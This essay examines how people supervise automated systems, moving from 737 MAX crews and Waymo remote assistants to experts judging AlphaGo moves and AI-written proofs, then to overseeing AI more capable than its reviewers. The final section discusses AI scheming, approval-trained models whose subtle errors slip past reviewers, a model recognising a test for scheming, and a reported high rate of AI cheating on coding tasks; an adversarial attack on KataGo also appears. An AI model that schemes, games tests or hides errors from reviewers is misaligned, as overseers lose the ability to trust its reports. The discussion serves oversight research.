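| Flight | What the crew did about the nose-down trim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | Countered it several times, then used the cutout switches. The captain turned the trim back on, the problem returned, and he cut it out again | Landed, trimming by hand |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered it more than 20 times in about six minutes, the last few times only partly | Crashed, 189 deaths |
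| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered it twice, then apparently used the cutout switches with the aircraft still out of trim. Apparently turned the trim back on about half a minute before impact | Crashed, 157 deaths |

None of the crews carried out the stabiliser procedure as soon as the trim first moved, although Boeing had assumed they would. Even the crew that landed safely went through several rounds of trimming and three checklists.

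The crews had difficulty partly because the runaway stabiliser, which pilots train for, came with alerts that pointed to other procedures. They also lacked information. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that added details of what pilots would notice if the sensor failed and told them to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position.

The Ethiopian crash came four months after that order. The crew discussed the cutout switches and seem to have used them, so they had probably worked out at least part of the problem. But by then they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. A supervisor who finds the right answer late may have to apply it in much worse conditions than those in which engineers tested it.

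When the NTSB (2019) announced its findings, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions behind the certification and what these crews faced. He added that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which was a task for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. The problem with such assumptions had been known since at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry found no method for estimating how likely crews were to make errors with a particular design.

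### What has changed in certification

The NTSB recommended that when manufacturers assume a crew will respond correctly, they consider every alert the crew might see. It also asked the FAA to develop validated ways of testing such assumptions and to require displays that tell pilots which action to take first.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to be based on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and to account for what human factors experts generally agree is realistic. The U.S. Code bars certification of a new airliner design if the manufacturer doesn't meet this standard, but the ban takes effect only after the FAA issues related regulations. The provision doesn't address the whole problem, because a crew can respond quickly to the wrong alert.

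The FAA has moved more slowly on the rest. When a committee advised it to use multiple failure modes and realistic crew skills in safety assessments, the FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate its existing rules and industry standards. Two years later, it standardised the criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls, in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The agency also replaced the guidance that the NTSB had criticised with *AC 25.1309-1B*, which has sections on justifying assumptions and on flight crew action.

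A review by GAMA (2023), an association of aircraft makers, listed "representative pilots" among twelve topics that needed work. GAMA then published guidance on choosing pilots for tests, *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025). A manufacturer's own test pilots probably know its systems far better than the airline pilots who will fly the aircraft, just as roboticists who correct their own robots know how those robots fail. A test with ordinary pilots and realistic alerts would have been a much better check on the MCAS assumption, but it would still have covered only the faults that the engineers had thought of.

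### The school bus in Austin

Driverless cars also send people requests for help, usually about smaller things. In remote assistance, a car sends a question to a person in an office, who replies with information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its trucks act on such advice only if they can do so safely. Waymo's letter to the senator describes a similar arrangement for its robotaxis. Waymo's assistants don't watch any car continuously. They answer a request from whichever car needs help, then return to a pool to wait for the next one. A request takes a matter of seconds on average.

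The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a wrong answer from a remote assistant. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

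The label was clearly wrong, but the error is hard to blame on unfamiliarity. School buses with flashing lights are common in the United States, the assistant was working in Michigan, and it was a clear day. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence, since Waymo also employs assistants in the Philippines who need only a local one. An assistant in Michigan probably had a US licence. In any case, the assistant only had to identify what was in front of the car, which takes no knowledge of Texas traffic law.

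A poor view is one possible explanation. The assistant had to rely on the images the car sent, which the NTSB has not published. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo, and may have briefly blocked the view. If the assistant saw a still image, the bus's lights could have been between flashes, although the stop arms should still have been visible.

A slow connection is a less likely cause, though the senator's staff also suggest it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical delay from its US centres at about 150 milliseconds each way. The bus was standing still, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

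The question itself may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could mean that either part is false or that the assistant couldn't see any signals. Waymo has not said whether the assistant could reply "I can't tell". The question also covers only the facts, not how the answer will affect what the car does. A wrong "Yes" makes an empty car wait a little longer, but a wrong "No" may send it past children who are crossing the road. An unsure assistant might have answered more cautiously if asked "Is it safe to stop waiting?"

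Other drivers may also have influenced the assistant, since a person who sees traffic passing a bus could easily conclude that its signals are off. Besides the three vehicles next to the bus, a fourth passed on the Waymo's side of the road just before the assistant answered, and a fifth followed the Waymo past the bus. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that the passing cars had prompted the Waymo's question, but the NTSB's account does not give a reason for it.

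Haste or routine may also be the cause. Waymo scores its assistants on correctness and handling time, so they have a reason to answer quickly. If most such questions have a harmless answer, assistants may start to give it out of habit, much as the testers of a coding agent did when they kept approving commands. But Waymo also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake, which gives assistants a reason to be careful.

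The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause, so all of these explanations are still guesses. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported in November that the investigation was still open. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take one to two years.

### Why the car followed the wrong answer

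Waymo says that its cars can reject an assistant's advice, but the senator's staff argue that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The safeguard probably works better for some kinds of advice than for others. In an example from Waymo's letter, an assistant suggested a path around an obstacle, and the car waited because it had itself detected an approaching cyclist. In Austin, the car asked about the one thing it was unsure of, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. It could have waited because it was unsure, but then asking would have served little purpose.

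The assistant's mistake also can't explain the wider problem. Waymo had recalled its software the month before because cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company had updated the software on 17 November 2025 and believed this had solved the problem. The Austin school district had counted at least 19 violations by then or soon after. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to examine whether the update had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Published accounts do not specify how many of these involved a remote assistant.

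### When many cars ask at once

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

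These questions about dark traffic lights were unusual for the cars but easy for the human assistants. They were difficult to handle because they all came at once. A single event such as a power cut, a flood or a new kind of road sign can produce thousands of strange cases within hours, so a staffing plan that assumes they are scattered at random may provide too few supervisors.

Even a moderate surge can overwhelm the people answering. In an invented example, 70 assistants each take 20 seconds per question, so together they can answer 210 a minute. They can handle 150 questions a minute without long waits, but if 400 arrive, the queue grows by 190 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,900 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about nine minutes to reach a person. The assistants could clear the queue faster by thinking less about each answer.

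Waymo reports delays that day and does not mention wrong answers. But errors are also more likely to repeat when questions arrive in clusters. If the assistants share a misconception about one kind of situation, a single event can present them with that situation hundreds of times, and each wrong answer goes to a different car.

Assistants who answer each car separately can also lack information they need. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking each other, so they may have needed to move in a particular order. An assistant who sees one car's question at a time can't work out that order, however experienced they are.

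Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the number of questions sent to humans, which makes sense when the right answer is known in advance, but it doesn't help with other kinds of unusual event.

### Screeners who overruled a faulty score

People in deployed systems also catch machine errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate ("screen in") reports of possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a statistical tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for most cases, based on public records about the family. If the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and the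 screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some database queries return zeros instead of the actual values, which fed wrong inputs into the tool. As a result, some screeners had seen wrong scores without knowing it. The researchers could work out afterwards what the scores should have been, and they analysed 11,802 cases in which the screener had a real choice.

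Screeners did not investigate 34% of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 43% of those it would not have marked if it had worked properly. The gap between right and wrong markings must be slightly larger than this 9-point difference, because the 34% includes the wrong markings.

Screeners did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported their decisions. Caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, and for only 15% of the other investigated families in that range. For cases that should have been mandatory, the screening rate was about the same whatever score the screener saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too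 low.

The screeners generally used the tool's scores but still resisted many of the wrong ones. After the tool arrived, the share of high-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%.

The evidence is limited because De-Arteaga and colleagues could not assign wrong scores at random, so cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. Most of the errors were also small. A screener who followed a wrong marking did not necessarily make a mistake, because "wrong" means only that the corrected tool would have given a different score. A family just below the threshold might well have needed an investigation.

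The screeners also had two advantages that the Waymo assistant lacked. They had heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves, so the fault did not affect their own information, and they had been trained to decide without a score. The fault was new to them but the families' situations were familiar, so they could catch the tool's errors without knowing it was faulty. This is good evidence for human review of familiar cases when a machine fails in an unfamiliar way, but it provides little evidence about cases that are new to the reviewer. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start work after a tool is in place, and never learn to do without it, would catch as many errors.

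People may also resist errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high. The screeners, by contrast, were better at spotting scores that were too low.

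### The missing denominator

The Allegheny study could calculate rates because the county had recorded every case, including those that went well. Incident reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't give a rate on their own. If two companies' remote assistants each made ten serious mistakes last year, the incident reports could look identical even if one group had given a thousand answers and the other a million. Their rates of serious mistakes would be 1% and 0.001%.

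One of the three 737 MAX crews landed safely, but that is almost no evidence of how often crews in general would recover from the fault. Investigators can sometimes look for similar cases that ended well, as they did after the 2009 Air France crash. Companies that use remote assistance have the totals but have not published them. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and his office reports that all seven refused to say. Waymo also declined to describe any incidents in which remote assistance played a part, calling such details confidential. According to Bot Mutiny, the total is also withheld from NHTSA's published summary of the school-bus incidents.

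Without totals, people can make opposite claims about the same record. Waymo said its November 2025 update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars had met and how often human drivers pass one in the same places. In the January incident, five other vehicles also passed the bus, which suggests the human rate is not low on that street.

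Whether an incident becomes public depends partly on who is watching. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its first investigation because of media reports. Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that catch passing vehicles. In Atlanta, someone has to see the car pass the bus. If an assistant wrongly tells a car to keep waiting, the passengers may be annoyed, but no camera will record a violation. The public record therefore contains mostly cases where a car went when it should have waited, and a company that trained its assistants on that record alone might make them too cautious.

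Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant replies, so the right denominator is the number of answers the cars actually used, not the total number of requests. Those answers probably come from harder cases than the average request. A useful record would count them by type of situation and show how often each type comes up, so that an outsider could compare common situations with rare ones.

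Waymo already scores a sample of its assistants' work for correctness, and Tesla told the senator that trained staff audit randomly chosen help requests. Random audits include answers that caused no trouble, so they could provide an error rate that incident reports can't. In ordinary situations, the auditor can replay the video to see what the right answer was. But the auditor may have no more experience with a rare situation than the person who gave the answer, and would then need to check what happened afterwards.

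## Leading experts judging novel machine moves and proofs

An organisation can replace a weak auditor with a stronger one, but when a machine does something no person has done before, even the leading experts have no experience of it. Their judgements are easiest to check in Go, chess and mathematics, where a stronger program or a formal proof can later show whether they were right.

### Move 37

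In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone in a largely open area on the right of the board. One commentator called the move very strange, and the other at first thought it was a mistake. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, thought the move had been relayed incorrectly, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a web page by someone who was watching. Lee left the room for a while and took nearly 15 minutes to answer.

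Opinion of the move soon changed. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who had lost five straight games to AlphaGo, at first found it odd, then called it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls the move "exceptionally strong" and uses it as an example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

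If Redmond's first reaction had been a training label, it would have taught AlphaGo to avoid the move. So leading experts can mistake a strong new move for a blunder, but a single case can't show how often they do. If experts call 20 of a program's moves mistakes and 15 of them are, the experts are right three times out of four, but people will talk about the other five. People remember move 37 because AlphaGo won. A post in the forum discussion *what was so great about move 37* argues that people credited the program with creativity only after Lee had lost. Winning a game also doesn't prove that every move in it was good.

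Near the end of the match's first game, Redmond still called it "very close", while the head of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, knew that AlphaGo was winning, according to Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game looked like a mistake, and that commentators went back and forth about who was ahead. A journalist and the program's owner chose these highlights, so they don't show how often the experts were wrong either.

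### Teaching chess champions a program's ideas

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, for ideas that do not appear in human games. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The researchers treat a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity, written as a list of numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had considered, and computed the simplest direction that scored the chosen line higher at every step. They kept a concept only if examples of it could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not explain them better than human games did.

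Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster found AlphaZero's solution.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lessons | Solved after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
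| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would be eight or more rises about 5% of the time.

The study had no human control group, such as grandmasters who studied unrelated positions before trying the second set of puzzles. The second set may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have started looking for counterintuitive moves after seeing a dozen or more counterintuitive solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the result a proof of concept. They ran a control on the AI student, which learned a concept faster from examples of that concept than from random positions, but that is weak evidence about people.

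The scores before the lessons matter more for supervision. World champions disagreed with AlphaZero on three quarters of these puzzles. They would probably disagree much less often in ordinary positions, since the researchers looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed with each other.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defense of Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and get the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. A supervisor judging the first move alone would have had little reason to approve it.

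The study's earlier version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one. Similarly, most of the chess specialists described earlier had considered the right plan and rejected it.

### How professional Go changed

Experts can also learn from machines over years. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to compare the chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after the program's choice. The quality of play stayed roughly flat for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs.

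The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves unlike any earlier game in their data. Before 2016, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

Before AlphaGo, professionals generally played worse when they departed from known sequences of moves. But the position just before a novel move had occurred in earlier games, so this measures the quality of new ideas rather than judgement in unfamiliar positions. Later moves are better evidence of that judgement, because by move 21, 99% of games differed from every earlier game. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also improved after AlphaGo.

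Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's, and in replies to opponents whose last move had differed from KataGo's. Only the timing links the improvement to AI, but it is hard to think of another cause that fits so well after 66 years in which quality barely changed.

These players had the conditions that Kahneman and Klein say intuition needs. The game had fixed rules, and programs could grade any move within seconds. People who supervise a new kind of system rarely have such a good independent way to check their judgments. If they can only check them against the system itself, they may learn its mistakes along with its strengths.

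### When people read the board better

KataGo does make mistakes, including some that people can see. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The program gets KataGo's stones to form a closed loop, then captures the loop because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. This works even when KataGo uses up to ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

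KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training, but the weakness remained. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), new versions of the attack won 65% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo and 56% against one from May 2024. The researchers consider the shapes involved easy for a human to handle correctly, but they don't report how often people do so.

A person could therefore correct KataGo where it badly needed correcting. Someone who understands why stones get captured can apply the same reasoning to a loop as to any other shape. However, it took another program to find the weakness, and a supervisor watching ordinary games might never have come across it.

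A supervisor who overrules a machine in an unfamiliar situation is better justified if they have an argument that others can check. An expert might feel equally sure that the machine was wrong about the loop and about move 37. With the loop, they can show move by move how the stones will be captured, but the commentators on move 37 had only their sense of what a good move normally looks like.

### Mathematicians refereeing AI proofs

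Human judges should be well suited to assessing mathematical proofs, because a proof is an argument that others can check. *First Proof* (2026) introduced a project for testing AI systems on unpublished research problems, and notes that only human experts can currently assess the answers. For the project's second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 30 mathematicians to grade 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten problems. Two or three specialists graded each solution without knowing which system had written it.

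| Editors' decision | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

The top two categories counted as a pass. The editors' summaries mention only a few disagreements, and none over whether a solution should pass. For one solution, a referee thought it essentially flawless and the other asked for minor revisions. For another, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions.

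This suggests that individual referees seldom missed a fatal flaw that their colleagues caught. If each of two referees independently missed such flaws 10% of the time, they would disagree on 18% of flawed solutions, or about four of the 22 that failed. But many of the failures were easy to spot. Several solutions were openly incomplete, and two were attempted proofs of the opposite of the right answer. The problems' authors also had their own solutions already, which nobody has for an open problem.

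Agreement among referees can't reveal a flaw they all missed. Because their verdicts were also the standard of correctness, the exercise can't show how often experts accept flawed AI proofs. Later work has the same limitation. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests automatic checkers on 16 of these solutions, 13 of them flawed, and treats the 24 errors that referees found as the complete list, so a checker would get no credit for finding a real error they missed. For problems from the first round, *RMA* (2026) at least shows when experts disagree, by marking a solution "inconclusive" unless they all reach the same verdict.

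Researchers could measure how often referees miss errors by planting errors in correct proofs, or by translating proofs that referees have passed into a form that a computer can check.

The referees' reports do show where a less expert reader would go wrong. The AI systems often worked through routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest one, sometimes by calling it standard, so someone who checked ten steps at random might find them all correct. One solution cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with negligible exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding that error. All three referees noticed that another solution attributed the key result to a paper by the problem's author that doesn't contain it.

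One solution depended on a claim that its citations didn't support. The referees spent a long time on the claim and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They could reject the solution without settling whether the claim was true, because a proof has to justify its claims. A pilot labelling a drone's flight, by contrast, has to know which way the drone should turn.

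### How a proof checker replaces the referee

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, and Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. Users write the theorem and its proof as code, and can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Every step must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or theorems already proved. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks this and accepts or rejects the proof.

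The kernel applies the same rules to every argument, so its results, unlike human supervisors' judgments, don't become less reliable as the mathematics becomes less familiar.

For a long time, writing formal proofs took too much work for most purposes. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 person-years and was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

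The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found a proof with the company's AI model Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the publication consisted of Lean code and a four-page note, with no conventional paper.

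Just reading the 17 million lines, at five seconds a line, would take a person about 12 years of full-time work. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. All 175,187 parts of the code compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an author could otherwise add an axiom that assumes the conclusion.

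A checker can itself contain errors, and Lean had needed a fix for one earlier in 2026. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, therefore relied on several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The communities ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute any code, so nothing hidden in the source files could interfere. They certified the proof as correct, which didn't require anyone to follow the argument, and they look forward to work that will explain its new ideas.

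### What people still have to judge

A proof checker confirms that code proves a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement expresses what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

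Someone would soon notice that mistake, because a false statement can't be proved. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone excludes zero but types *a* in place of *b*, so that the statement becomes *a*^*n* + *a*^*n* never equals *c*^*n*. This is true but much easier to prove, since it is equivalent to the fact that the *n*th root of 2 is not a fraction. The proof would pass every check, and only a careful reader would notice that it wasn't a proof of Fermat's theorem.

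The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The release also proved related results about Dirichlet L-functions, using its own formal statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty or so lines that state all these results and points out that two of the additional statements depend on a strict inequality. Without it, they would be false, because they would cover genuine zeros that break the rule.

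Other statements are much harder to vet. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

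The strongest evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a wrong definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that let in things that don't belong, because the theorem would still be true and the proof would still pass.

A Lean file may also prove something other than the result people associate with it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and someone who knows Lean can usually spot the difference if they check.

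Unfamiliarity therefore still matters when people judge definitions. Mathematicians have worked with the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years and know what a correct statement of it should contain. If an AI system defines a new kind of object and proves a theorem about it, experts will have no established meaning to compare the definition with.

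## Arguments and proposals for overseeing systems more capable than their supervisors

Whether a new AI system is safe to release depends on how it will behave in situations it hasn't encountered yet, which a proof checker can't determine. The people who have to decide have never dealt with a system like it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that developers could get this decision badly wrong even with honest AI helpers and human reviewers who do their best.

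### How a safety assessment could mislead its readers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. One plan is to let AI agents do more and more of it, with each generation helping to show that the next is safe. The result is a safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the new system is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. Their argument then goes as follows:

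1. Producing the assessment involves tasks that have no clear test of success.
2. On some of these tasks, human judgement is wrong in systematic ways.
3. Training agents for human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers overlook.
4. Some of the agents' errors will not resemble human ones, which makes them harder to find.
5. Nobody can safely find the errors by releasing the system and seeing what happens.

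They conclude that a developer could confidently release a dangerous system. They argue that this could happen and don't estimate how likely it is.

A task without a clear test of success is not necessarily hard. People reliably recognise buses in photographs, though nobody can write down a rule for doing so. It is much harder to judge how much an honesty test on a weak model reveals about a stronger one, or to combine studies that share an assumption. The combined result can be badly wrong even if no single study contains a mistake. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a system is scheming, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten amount to the same measurement repeated, they count as one study and the probability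 is 33%.

Bowkis and colleagues support their claim that human judgement is systematically flawed mainly with history, such as the wide acceptance in nineteenth-century physics of an "aether" that carried light. Experiments on research ideas provide more direct evidence. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed specialists pairs of published ideas on five topics, including alignment, and asked which idea in each pair had performed better when tested. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right on 48.9% of them, which is about chance. The specialists matched their own majority 75% of the time, compared with about 69% expected from five people tossing coins, so they were not just guessing. They seem to have shared some preferences that had little to do with which ideas worked.

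People may also overrate machine-generated ideas in particular. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had scored the model's higher than the experts'.

| Average effectiveness score out of 10 | Before anyone tried the ideas | After the experiments |
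|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The scores given after the experiments are still opinions. The final gap between the groups could be due to chance, but the larger fall in scores for the AI ideas is statistically significant. Both studies used questions that an experiment could settle, so applying their results to conclusions about future AI systems is an extrapolation.

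Training a model for approval can reduce the errors reviewers notice more than the errors they miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the 80 obvious ones and 10% of the 20 subtle ones. They find 74 and miss 26. Training then removes nine tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Of the 28 that remain, reviewers find about 9 and miss about 19. The model has improved, but reviewers who now see 9 errors instead of 74 will probably greatly overestimate the improvement. If training also creates new subtle errors, the number they miss can rise, as the disputed 2024 experiment with models trained for approval seemed to show.

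There is less evidence that AI mistakes are hard to spot because they are unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could let the model being tested recognize the test. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites findings that AI-written reviews of papers focus on technical validity and cover novelty less than expert reviews do. AI work can therefore differ systematically from human work, but this doesn't show that people miss the differences, and a strange mistake may even be easier to notice.

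Alignment research inherently lacks safe feedback. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, compares the problem to testing a drug. A test in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a patient, while a test on a patient is informative but may be fatal. Capabilities researchers have good tests between these extremes, because a bad idea eventually leads to a disappointing benchmark score. For alignment, the most direct test is to release a powerful system that may be misaligned. How much this matters depends on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, which nobody has measured.

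Other parts of the argument are forecasts. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents with shared training to repeat each other's errors, and think future alignment methods may rest on arguments that no human can follow. They also cite an April 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, but accept that many such errors are still easy to catch.

Some readers have objected that people who know AI research contains hidden errors will trust it less, so the main harm will be wasted work rather than false confidence. That is plausible for a cautious reader. But general distrust doesn't tell a developer which results to discount, and a developer who wants to release a system has a reason to discount too little.

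### When values are what fails

A safety assessment is accurate or inaccurate, even if nobody can tell which. In two posts from December 2018, both listed on the topic page *Human-AI Safety*, computer engineer Wei Dai described a problem that remains even when people have all the facts.

Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs far from their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different, since they formed in a limited range of situations and may give more or less arbitrary answers outside it. An AI could take people out of that range without meaning harm, for instance by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt. It could also come across arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive while trying to find out what people most want. Others could use AI to manipulate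 people on purpose. Dai expected this to be easier than defending against it, because a manipulator can measure whether the target has changed their mind, while it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information.

Dai gave the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem conscious. The player must then decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, whether saving it first helps if they never plan to resume it, and whether it matters if identical copies are running elsewhere. Keeping the game running isn't automatically the safe choice, because it uses resources that could do more good in other ways.

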